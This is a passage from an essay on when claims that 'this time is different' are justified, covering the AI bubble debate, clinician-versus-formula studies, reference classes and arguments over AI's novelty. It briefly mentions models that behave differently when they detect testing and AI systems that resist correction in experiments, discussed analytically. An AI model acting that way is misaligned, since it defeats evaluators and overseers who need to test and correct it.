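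The investor Ruchir Sharma argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that the AI boom is a bubble. In Huxiu's Chinese translation, *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), he looks for four excesses and finds them all: prices that are too high, too many people holding the shares, too much investment and too much debt. Technology giants put money into AI companies, which spend it on the giants' own services, so the giants' revenue rises. The giants' leases and other off-balance-sheet obligations will add about $3 trillion over the next decade. He expects the bond market to end the boom when lenders demand higher interest and companies can no longer finance the expansion.

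Minsky would have recognized the growing debt. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman that when he first suspected a bubble, in 2025, the giants were paying for most of the building out of their own income, and that they have since borrowed far more. A company that builds with its own cash may waste the money, but it does not have to sell anything when interest rates rise.

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, is less sure. In January 2026 he said there was no AI bubble because companies were still buying back their own shares, and he regards executives as well-informed investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that by November Lamont had changed his mind and put the chance of a bubble at 70%. American companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in a year. But $2.2 trillion of that came from the rocket and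 AI company SpaceX, which Lamont's method counts at its full market value. He could not say whether other companies were selling shares because the shares were expensive or because they needed money for data centers. He called the market possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued."

The best reply to all this is that the profits are real. O'Mahony (2026), in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble*, observes that earnings in the American technology sector had grown so fast that shares became cheaper relative to earnings even as their prices rose. In 1999, many internet companies had no earnings. Raso adds, from Anthropic's filing, that the company takes in $2.08 for every dollar it spends on computing. (This can be true alongside the $104 billion because a net loss covers many costs besides computing.) He also argues that building data centers is a one-off expense that will drop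 once they are finished. Nouriel Roubini, who made his name by predicting the 2008 crisis, grants in *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026) that the circular financing is a valid concern but thinks people have exaggerated the danger. In Bloomberg's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026), he expects AI to help raise American growth to as much as 4% a year by the end of the decade.

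High earnings don't settle the matter, because many of them depend on the boom. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that cost the chipmaker $30 billion to produce. The chipmaker books a $70 billion profit this year. The buyer spreads its cost over five years, so it books only a $20 billion expense. Together they report $50 billion more profit, before any customer has paid for any AI. If the buyer orders nothing next year, the chipmaker's profit disappears and the buyer still has $20 billion to write off. So if Raso is right that spending will fall once the data centers are up, much of the sector's profit will fall too.

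Minsky made the same point about whole economies with a simplified model in which total profits equal total investment plus the government's deficit. The investment firm GMO (2026) notes that in March 2000 investors paid a record 35 times earnings when earnings were also at a record. They were counting the good times twice, once in the earnings and again in the multiple they paid for them.

The economist Jason Furman gave Krugman another reason not to be too confident about a bubble. A small chance of an enormous payoff can justify a high price. If a company had a 5% chance of ending up worth $35 trillion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing, $1.75 trillion would be a fair price for it, leaving aside the years of waiting. Such a price will usually look foolish afterward, so a collapse would not prove that buyers had been wrong. Furman also remembers calling Tesla a bubble in April 2017,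 and its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. But he also points out that customers can switch between AI models in minutes, so it is hard to see how any one company could keep the gains. The railway companies had the same problem wherever two lines served the same town.

The case for a bubble is stronger, mainly because of the borrowing and because the spending produces so much of the profit that is supposed to justify it. Nobody can say when it would burst, or whether prices will look high in ten years. Several people who worry most about the investment think well of the technology. Rajan (2026), in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, finds that AI models can write referee reports on his papers that rival human ones, but still doubts that investors' euphoria is justified. Sharma cites research finding that the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries all produced major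 bubbles. If so, a crash in AI shares would be poor evidence that AI does not work.

### Which claims about AI depend on belief

Claims about what AI companies are worth are market claims, so the record of financial crises fully applies to them, however capable the models are. Railway and internet stocks crashed even though both technologies did what their admirers had promised.

The adoption of a new technology depends partly on what firms and investors expect. Sharma reports that about 30% of Americans were using AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release, five times the share that used smartphones, the internet or electricity at the same stage. Some of that reflects usefulness and falling prices. But firms also buy AI because they expect their competitors to, and investors have subsidized some of the low prices. Adoption that grows quickly during a boom may slow if that funding runs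 out.

Claims about how society will respond to AI's dangers are reflexive, like the ozone warning. Predicting a disaster may help prevent it, and a disaster may become more likely if everybody is persuaded that there is nothing to fear. Forecasters should therefore state what they assume people will do. "AI will cause a catastrophe if companies deploy systems they cannot control" is much easier to judge later than "AI will cause a catastrophe."

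A trained system's abilities are a technical matter and do not depend on investors' opinions. If a model can find a flaw in a piece of software today, it will still be able to find that flaw after its maker's share price has halved. Anyone with access to the model can check, even if the company has an interest in a flattering result. Checking is messier than measuring the energy of fission because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which is a problem for the testers to solve.

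Forecasts of what future AI systems will do fall between claims about markets and claims about physical technologies, much as the chip roadmaps did. Training these systems takes chips, electricity and researchers, which people pay for because they expect the results to be worth it. A crash could therefore delay the next systems by years, and a forecast of rapid progress could turn out wrong even if the engineers had understood the technology correctly.

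## How often people who claim an exception turn out to be right

The history of financial crises doesn't provide a failure rate for claims that "this time is different." Researchers have come closer to measuring one in more ordinary settings, where people often claim that a case is an exception and the outcome can be checked afterward.

### Projects whose managers called them unique

*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of the managers of 219 completed IT projects, which came from 34 organizations and cost between $77,000 and $4.5 billion. The managers rated how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others, from 1 ("not unique at all") to 10 (one of a kind). *The Uniqueness Trap*, also by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, reports that 27% of the managers gave a rating of 7 or more.

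Cost figures were available for 167 of the projects. Each extra point on the scale went with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to nine. At five points per step, a project rated 10 would overrun by about 45 points more than a project rated 1. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also estimate that the risk of an overrun of 76% or more rises from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top, although their published coefficients give a figure closer to 30%. They found no link between the ratings and late delivery.

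They then compared the 59 projects rated 7 or higher with 6,219 others in a larger database. Every one of the 59 had a similar predecessor in the same organization or industry. Five were compliance projects at banks that had done such work before, and every other bank under the same regulator was implementing the same rules. At a logistics company, one manager gave a 10 to installing a standard warehouse package that the company already ran in nearly 1,000 other places. He explained that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before and he could find no local developers who knew it. That was a real difficulty, but the chief information officer could solve it by sending him developers.

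The managers who said that nothing comparable existed were wrong in all 59 cases. The standard was lenient, though, since a single earlier project of similar scope counted as a precedent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recall a conference where somebody proposed text messaging as a truly unique project, and others answered with the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine. If the telegraph is a precedent for texting, almost everything has a precedent. A precedent matters only if it helps predict something about the new project. These might have, because earlier communication technologies also tended to spread slowly at first and then very fast.

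The link with overruns is harder to interpret. The managers rated their projects after finishing them, and a manager who has just spent twice his budget has a reason to remember the project as special. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out statistically, so *The Uniqueness Trap* goes too far when it calls the bias the cause of the overruns. Difficulty may also make projects both feel unique and cost more. Managers gave higher ratings to projects with many unknowns in the design and shifting requirements. These features did not predict extreme overruns when the main analysis controlled for the ratings, but a model in the appendix finds a separate effect for the unknowns.

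The researchers found no unique project, so their data include no manager who was right to say his project had no precedent, and they cannot say how such projects fare. They conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, but actual uniqueness never varied in their data, so the correlation is undefined.

The closest they come to such a case is a story about Flyvbjerg himself. In 2004 a Swedish official asked him what it would cost to decommission the country's nuclear power plants. No country had carried out such a program, and Flyvbjerg said he couldn't help. The official had noticed that his consultants put the risk of a cost overrun below the usual figure for roads and railways, which people have been building for centuries. He thought this made no sense, and proposed using transport overruns as a minimum. Sweden adopted the approach. The consultants had made a confident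 estimate despite the lack of precedent, which was a reason to allow for more going wrong.

### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists have spent decades comparing experts with simple formulas. The expert, usually called the clinician, weighs the facts of a case in their head, while the formula adds them up with fixed weights. In 1957 the psychologist Paul Meehl counted 27 such comparisons. The formula did clearly better in 17, the two were roughly tied in the other ten, and the clinician did better in none.

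Later reviews are only slightly more favorable to clinicians. William Grove and colleagues (2000) analyzed 136 studies of health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%, depending on how they were counted. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) gathered 67 studies from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found that formulas were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous ones. Many individual comparisons are close to ties, but a formula costs far less than a clinician.

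*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a typical case. Interviewers in Pennsylvania rated prisoners who were up for parole, and researchers followed the released prisoners for a year. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the interviewers' ratings correlated with the outcomes at 0.06 or less. A formula that used only the type of offense, the number of convictions and the number of broken prison rules correlated at 0.22. That is still a weak correlation, but it is higher than that of the interviewers, who had met the prisoners and could see their records.

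Such contests show who predicts better over a whole run of cases, but not whether experts know when to overrule a formula, which is closer to what someone claiming an exception has to know. A few experiments have tested that directly. In one, people had to pick the winners of a baseball award after learning that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they picked that candidate less often. Both groups would on average have done better by always picking that candidate. An earlier experiment on psychiatric diagnosis had the same result, but Dawes and colleagues caution that researchers have tested this in only a few settings.

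Dawes ran a test of his own on the admissions committee of his psychology department in Oregon. The department planned to reject every applicant below a certain level of grades and test scores. Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only the applicants above the line, then slipped in anyone below it who seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got a rating high enough to have a chance of admission. For every low scorer with an unusual strength, there was a high scorer with a comparable one. The low scorers' strengths were real, but they were not exceptions, because the rest of the class had such strengths too. (Dawes was measuring what the committee would have decided, and not whether the applicants would have made good psychologists.)

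Clinicians do best when they know something that the formula leaves out. In one intensive care unit, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. But its successor, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors at predicting who would survive. Formulas also have less of an advantage in diagnosis than in prognosis. In the few direct comparisons, simple diagnostic rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgment.

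This evidence comes from recurring cases for which someone has built and tested a formula. Nobody has a tested formula for what a new technology will do to an economy. A parole officer who ignores the formula is setting aside a known level of accuracy, while someone who rejects a comparison between AI and the railways is setting aside an analogy whose accuracy nobody has measured. The clinical studies are therefore strong evidence against ignoring the formula, but much weaker evidence against rejecting the analogy.

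Critics of formulas also object that formulas can't adjust when the world changes. Dawes and colleagues reply that such changes can be tested for. If a parole officer believes that past convictions stopped mattering after a certain year, a statistician can estimate their weight separately for cases before and after that year and compare the two. But the test needs a good number of cases from after the change, which a forecaster who has to decide at the start of a new era does not have.

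### Planners who override the computer

The largest body of evidence comes from companies that sell ordinary goods. Software forecasts each product's sales for the next month, and a planner may change the forecast. The actual sales are known soon afterward, so the planner's version and the software's can both be checked against them.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average, a much better result than the clinicians achieved. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the same research and shows which changes improved accuracy.

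The planners changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer, so they treated most forecasts as exceptions. Excluding a retailer, one of the four companies, their changes cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes helped most, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. Downward changes did much better than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when the software predicts sales of 600, the planner raises the forecast to 650, and customers buy 580. If the other three companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, their average error would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points.

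Fildes and Goodwin think planners' large changes to software forecasts work well because managers notice when one goes wrong. Planners therefore save them for occasions when they have solid information, such as a promotion missing from the software's data. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on planners having something to lose. A commentator who predicts an upheaval may face no penalty for being wrong, so the finding doesn't show that bold claims in general are more reliable than timid ones.

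Many of the retailer's planners were estimating how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, rather than the most likely sales, and had never written down which they meant. This helps explain why the planners' upward changes looked terrible at first, raising the average error from 32% to 65%.

Planners at one of the companies ignored all sales data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different." This is a small novelty claim, and Fildes and Goodwin saw no sign that anybody had tested it.

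Collopy's *Integration of statistical methods and judgment for time series forecasting* reviews 47 studies and finds that combining judgment with statistics generally helps when the experts know the field. Fildes and Goodwin's *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* followed a pharmaceutical company for fifteen years, with less favorable results. Only 51.3% of the managers' changes improved accuracy, and fewer than 45% of the smallest ones did, according to *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), a blog post from SAS, which sells forecasting software.

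### Keeping score

Meehl thought experts could overrule a formula when they knew one of those rare facts so decisive that anybody would set the statistics aside. For cases without such a fact, he proposed a test in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. When a clinician says that this patient is different, or that he feels surer than usual, people should check how often he was right when he felt that way before. His confidence is a reason to depart from the formula only if his surest overrides have beaten it.

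Measuring how often people who claim an exception are right requires a written record, because people misremember their own predictions. Few organizations keep one. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for changing a forecast, but none of the companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Recording reasons may also improve the forecasts themselves. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) describes an experiment in which people who had to record a reason for each change made better use of the statistical forecast and became more accurate. Keeping the statistical forecast unless someone explicitly asked to change it also helped.

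A technology forecaster could keep the same kind of record. Each entry would need the default forecast and the class of cases it comes from, the forecaster's own probability, the reason it differs from the default, her confidence in that reason, and a date by which anyone can see which forecast was right. AI forecasting tournaments already collect dated probabilities, so they would mainly need to add the default and the reason for departing from it.

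Suppose that one in ten products of a certain kind arrives by the date its developers promise. A forecaster picks ten of these products and gives each a 70% chance instead of 10%. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Each success adds 0.09 to her score and each failure adds 0.49. Someone who forecasts 10% for every product gets 0.81 for each success and 0.01 for each failure. If four of the ten arrive on time, both forecasters score 3.3. If five do, she scores 2.9 and the other forecaster scores 4.1, even though she expected seven successes. A forecaster's record can therefore show that she is worth listening to even if she is overconfident.

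A person who follows AI would need to log far more than ten overrides to tell whether they improve her forecasts. Even if her overrides help only half the time, eight or more will help in about one of every eighteen sets of ten. The sales planners produced thousands of forecasts, but she might make only a few dozen a year. She also has to log each override when she makes it, or she will mostly remember the good ones.

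The same record should include skeptics. A skeptic who predicts a stall when the measured trend points to rapid progress is also overriding a default. The two sides will often disagree about the default, since one starts from the recent trend and the other from the history of earlier technologies. They can write down both defaults and score everyone against each.

A track record can't settle the largest claims. Szilard had only one nuclear chain reaction to predict, and fifty correct predictions about when new chips would ship would not have shown that he was right about uranium. A listener in 1939 would have had to examine the physics. A bad record on small questions is a reason to distrust someone's confidence on a large one, but a good record is only mild support.

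## Mechanisms that the earlier cases lacked

A forecaster with no track record can still justify an exception by pointing to a feature of the case that the earlier cases lacked. Paul Meehl, who trusted formulas over experts in most matters, described what kind of feature would qualify.

### The broken leg

Meehl imagined a sociologist whose formula predicts which professors will go to the cinema on a given night. It gives a 90% chance for one professor who almost always goes. Then the sociologist hears that this professor has just broken his leg. Anyone would now set the formula aside. It leaves out broken legs only because they are so rare that none of the professors the sociologist studied had one.

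Four features make this exception sound:

1. The broken leg is an objective fact. An X-ray shows it, and two doctors would agree about it.
2. Its link to the outcome is near-certain, and almost everybody has seen it at work. People with a newly broken leg don't go to the cinema that evening.
3. The link does not depend on the other factors. A broken leg keeps professors at home whatever their age or subject, whereas heavy rain might keep in only those without a car.
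4. Nobody needs a doubtful theory to get from the fact to the outcome.

Most reasons for exceptions lack at least one of these. Suppose a friend reports that the professor seems low. Another friend may disagree about his mood, and even if he is low, he may still go to the cinema, as some people do because they feel low. If a psychoanalyst says that tonight's film will stir up the professor's feelings about his father, the prediction is only as reliable as psychoanalytic theory.

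The sociologist is still using statistics, however. He has moved the professor from the class of filmgoers to the class of people who broke a leg today, and we know from common experience that their base rate of going to a film is close to zero. Reclassifying doesn't help with events that have never happened before, for which Meehl allowed another method.

### Prediction from theory

A forecaster may also set the record aside if she has a well-tested theory and knows the system precisely enough to apply it. Physicists predicted the atomic bomb this way. By 1939 they had found that a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits, and each neutron can split another nucleus. If two of them do so every time, the number of splitting nuclei doubles at each step. After eighty doublings, which take less than a millionth of a second, about a kilogram of uranium has split. The physicists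 could predict this explosion without an earlier example because their argument relied only on how uranium nuclei behave.

Knowing the system was harder. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in England, estimated that about a pound of nearly pure uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is about fifty kilograms. They were right that a bomb was possible, but their estimate was too low by a factor of about a hundred because their guess at how readily neutrons split the metal was much too high.

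Five years later physicists had measured these quantities, and they trusted the calculation so far that the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima was of a design nobody had tested. They did test the plutonium bomb, in New Mexico. It relied on the same nuclear physics, but explosives had to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from every side, and nobody knew exactly how the metal would behave. The physicists at the test bet on its power, and their guesses ran from nothing at all to 45,000 tons of TNT. (It came to a little over 20,000.)

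Even a good theory gives wrong predictions if one of its inputs is wrong. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to release about as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT, but it released as much as 15 million tons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute to the explosion.

### The reference class problem

A mechanism is new only relative to some class of earlier cases, and every case belongs to many classes. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), David Manheim, a superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions), tries several classes to estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Men in North Korea can expect to live to 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Kim's hold on power may matter most, but he is the only member of the class of dictators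 who have a small nuclear arsenal and know that Libya's Qaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons program. Manheim concludes that people use a model of the world to choose a class. A demographer and a political scientist will choose different classes because they have different ideas about what kills dictators.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule for choosing a reference class, which is to use the narrowest one that has suitable statistics. The rule works when one class is part of another, as nonsmoking women of forty are part of the class of women of forty, but it fails when the classes only overlap.

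*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, the only Canadian former boy scout there, has a 99% chance of having sneaked in if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% with the scouts, and 33% with the Canadians.

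In this example, we can work out that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so one person must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. We couldn't have learned this from any choice of reference class, only from how the groups overlap. If twenty people had paid instead of ten, the puzzle would remain.

Switching to another philosophy of probability doesn't avoid the reference class problem. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), Hájek argued in 2007 that essentially all of them face some version of it. The paper also suggests that a complete physical theory could solve part of the problem.

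Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, set a higher standard. He called a class homogeneous if no further way of dividing it would change the rate of the outcome. Last year's thesis students are not homogeneous if those who already had their data were late less often than the rest. Anyone who claims novelty is claiming that the class is not homogeneous and that a particular difference divides it. As Roth and Tolbert point out, nobody can verify homogeneity from finite data, because it concerns every possible way of dividing the class. A skeptic therefore can't prove that no relevant difference exists, so the claimant has to show one.

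Roth and Tolbert found that the problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions of the same kind. Suppose a hospital has two models for predicting which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks, and both have looked accurate for every group anyone has checked. For 1,000 patients, one model predicts an average readmission chance of 30% and the other only 10%. The hospital can treat these patients as a new reference class and count how many return. If 120 do, the rate is 12%, and the hospital can make the first model more accurate by lowering its forecasts for that group. The hospital then looks for the next group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces the error, and error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, with the models agreeing about nearly everybody. Roth and Tolbert calculate that two fairly good models would need about 800 rounds and no more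 than 34,000 cases to come within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people.

None of this settles what Alfred did. Two models can agree about him and both be wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), the earlier paper that introduced the procedure, says that the procedure does not produce "correct" probabilities for individuals. The arrival of advanced AI is much more like Alfred's case than like that of a hospital's patients, because we have no set of 34,000 earlier arrivals to count.

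### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

Because there are so few comparable cases, people arguing about AI have often disagreed over whether it can be treated as an exception to its reference class at all. Robin Hanson's class consisted of four transitions, the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he used it to predict faster growth and to argue that no AI in a basement would take over the world, because early adopters had gained less from each transition than from the one before. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. Hanson expected to hear "excuses" for treating AI as an exception, and reminded readers that people had said the old rules didn't apply to dotcom companies.

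The record of planners gives Hanson good reason to be wary, but his argument doesn't depend only on his reference class. He also suggested that the early gains had shrunk because people had become better at sharing information and had come to depend on each other over larger distances. One commenter on his post reasonably asked whether these mechanisms apply to AI, noting that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, while a company can keep its AI's code on its own server. If so, one of Hanson's reasons for expecting only moderate inequality is weaker for AI than it was for farming.

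Stuart Armstrong, who studied predictions about AI at Oxford, doubts that the four transitions form a trend. In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), he objects that there are very few of them and that each has a decent explanation of its own. A reader replied that changes in how innovations spread might have caused all of the last three. Armstrong then asked whether a newly discovered trove of documents about the industrial revolution would change anybody's view of how farming began. The reader thought a large enough trove might.

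Eliezer Yudkowsky's condition for using the outside view is that the new case resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble one another. This works well for homework forecasts. When a comparison fails the condition, he calls it an analogy, which can't be assumed to be as accurate as those forecasts. But the past cases also need to resemble one another, because otherwise a new case can meet the condition just because the past cases differ so much. Animal brains and steam engines, for example, have so little in common that AI hardly looks out of place beside them.

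When Hanson proposed his class of supposedly unique predictions, Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Yudkowsky holds that an outside view exists only where you can look up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing.

In the comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson replied that the inside and outside views are two ends of a continuum. Everybody reasons with abstractions, he argued, and the question is how well grounded they are. He asked Yudkowsky to state what the terms "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and to check how well other people had predicted things with them. Yudkowsky wanted to drop the labels, list the events themselves and see how much those events imply about AI. Both suggestions are good, and a forecaster can follow them together.

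Instead of a reference class, Yudkowsky offered causal reasoning that yields only vague, qualitative predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast. He defended this approach in the post *the weak inside view* (2008), where a critic commented that a prediction nobody can refute is no better than unfalsifiable science. Yudkowsky replied that he could not produce numbers he did not have. His reply is honest, but without numbers nobody can score such predictions, so there is no evidence that they do better than chance.

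Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted to end arguments over who has the outside view. He proposed that people permanently drop the phrase "outside view" and name the particular method they are using. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong found this too absolute, since people also misuse the words "truth" and "entropy" and nobody proposes to abolish those. Another reader kept using the phrase because it marks a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version of the proposal sensible but stood by his own.

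His proposal works particularly well for novelty claims. Someone who says "on the outside view, AI will not change much" would have to replace "on the outside view" with a specific class, such as "in the class of general-purpose technologies since 1750". Readers would then know which earlier cases to compare with AI when looking for a difference.

### Four mechanisms said to be new in AI

Hanson thinks that for most problems, people should wait until the trouble appears in a substantial form. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he said that the case for starting early mostly "comes down to arguments that this is an exception." Four of the mechanisms in those arguments can be checked against Meehl's four features.

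**AI that does AI research.** A better AI could speed up the research that produces the next one. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, though trials are needed to show how much research they can do alone. Whether progress accelerates as a result depends heavily on other factors, such as how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes twelve months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and any number of doublings would fit into four years. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. Research does tend to get harder. For example, the chip industry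 needed about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of its chips. Some research also has to wait for experiments, which need chips of their own. A partial precedent is that engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing runaway progress.

**Cheap copying of a skilled worker** comes closest to a broken leg, because everybody with a computer knows that software copies exactly, and it takes no theory to see that a second copy can do whatever the first can. Each surgeon takes more than a decade to train, but once a model can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. How much this changes depends on the number of chips, how much of the job the model can really do, and whether anybody wants a thousand times as much of the work. The copies also share their blind spots,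 so a thousand of them catch each other's mistakes less well than a thousand people would. The mechanism isn't entirely new. When films got soundtracks in the late 1920s, one recording replaced the orchestras in thousands of cinemas. But a recording can only repeat one performance, while a copied model can take on a task that its maker never saw.

**Machines that pursue goals.** Some AI systems already work toward an objective through many steps that nobody spelled out, which is observable and new among machines. The fear is that they will resist correction, which a failing dam cannot do. The main argument for this is theoretical. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off. That is plausible, and some models have behaved this way in contrived experiments, but it is much less well established than the fact that broken legs keep people at home. The comparison also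 depends on the reference class, because goals set AI apart from earlier technologies but not from employees, armies or animals, which people have long controlled with mixed success.

**Replacing thought in general.** Farm machinery replaced muscle, and the people it displaced found work that needed hands and brains. If AI can do every kind of mental work better and more cheaply than people can, the people it displaces can't move to another kind of mental work. This reasoning is short and needs little theory, but it has difficulty with the first feature because its premise is still a forecast. The forecast may well come true, but it isn't yet a reason to set aside the earlier cases. Speed is a separate question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, expect its effects to arrive gradually. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that they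 may at first, but objects that a slow change can still be different in kind.

So none of the four mechanisms has all of Meehl's features. That doesn't make any of them false, and a mechanism can still justify moving some way from the base rate without discarding it. For now, theory doesn't justify setting the base rate aside either. Developers can read every number inside a trained model, but they have no well-tested theory for predicting from those numbers what the model will do, let alone what will happen to an economy that uses it.

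### The charge that such claims cannot lose

*But AI is Different*, an unsigned essay from 2026, makes the more serious accusation that no observation could count against claims about advanced AI. When skeptics point out that societies controlled slaves for millennia, believers answer that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, lies outside any such sample. When skeptics name a bottleneck, such as chip supply, believers answer that a clever enough system will find a way around it. Because nobody has specified the system, believers can claim that it differs from any comparison in whatever way their argument requires. The essay gives this as the reason people with the same facts put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%.

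The accusation is fair against anyone who says only that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way, but much less fair against the mechanisms above, because each of them could turn out to be wrong. The argument from copying would fail if running a copy cost more than hiring a person. The argument from AI research would be in doubt if AI took over most of the research and progress did not speed up.

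The essay also claims that arguments of this form have a poor forecasting record, but doesn't count how many failed. It adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. That doesn't follow, because doctors often can't say what caused a particular patient's cancer, yet they can predict fairly well how it will progress untreated.

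In a reply under the essay, Luci, which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent with a stake in the matter, argued that the charge also applies to skeptics. If the evidence is too thin to take AI out of a reference class, it is also too thin to put AI into one, so a skeptic who confidently groups AI with past technology panics is making the same mistake. This is right about confident skeptics. Luci concluded that everybody should be very uncertain, and that with stakes this lopsided, uncertainty is a reason for caution. But a very uncertain person may still think a disaster unlikely, and how much caution is justified also depends on its downsides.

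Another reader thought that the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether AI will automate all mental work. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but nobody could have described a mechanism by which they would.

### Naming the old cause

Armstrong shows how a good explanation can settle an argument about which class a case belongs to. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, the scores will rise whether or not the children learn more. To decide whether the law also applies to a central bank that targets national output, Armstrong asks why targets spoil measures, rather than which earlier cases look most like a central bank. The answer is that the people who gain from a better number can also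 tamper with it. A shoe factory manager who gets a bonus for every pair can turn out bad shoes. But his sales are such a tiny part of national output that he has no reason to falsify them to move interest rates. The central bank is therefore a real exception, because the mechanism that spoiled the test scores is missing.

A justified claim that this time is different needs evidence of what produced the old outcomes and evidence that this cause is missing or changed in the new case. Claims based on the postwar bank controls met this test, while those based on the novelties of 1929 did not.

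The forum post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* fails the first half. It discards the old base rates because a model can now "spin up a startup in an afternoon." That largely removes the cause of failure if most startups failed because their founders could not afford programmers, but not if they failed because nobody wanted to buy what they built. Faster building also helps their competitors.

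Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, do better because they check whether the AI boom shares the cause they identify for past busts. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies and found about 200 booms that required a physical buildout, such as British bicycle making in the 1890s. Three in four ended in a bust, in which shares fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Warren and Gildea attribute the busts to companies building ahead of their paying customers. By their estimate, revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service, so AI companies have not done this so far.

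Their exception may not last. Revenue has to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7 times in all, to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. The measure also leaves out data centers still under construction. British railways in the 1840s also had paying passengers on their existing lines when promoters set out to build several times as many lines.

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) applies something like the test when he objects to treating the race to build AI as a second Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government paid for the bomb and could have stopped paying, whereas private investors and lenders are paying for much of AI. This difference can be checked, and it affects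 whether anybody could halt the work. It doesn't show that we may be in "a radically new script," as Tooze also suggests, because private investors paid for the railways too.

The test would have been useful in 2019, when Hanson gave his interview. AI Impacts summarized his view: the AI boom of the time did not seem different from previous ones, and human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Most of that century is still to come, but the comparison with earlier booms has already failed, since none of them produced programs that could draft an academic paper. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, which followed rules that engineers wrote by hand after interviewing specialists. Every new situation needed more rules, the big systems became too expensive to maintain, and the boom ended by about 1990. Researchers in the 1960s had built machines that learned from examples, but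 computers then were far too slow to train large ones. By 2019, the leading systems learned from data, ran on fast chips, and kept improving as developers added more of both. Anyone who had asked what ended the earlier booms could have seen that those causes had changed, though not how far the new method would go.

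## How strong the evidence must be to override a low base rate

Bayes' rule shows how far a new mechanism should move a forecaster from the base rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds

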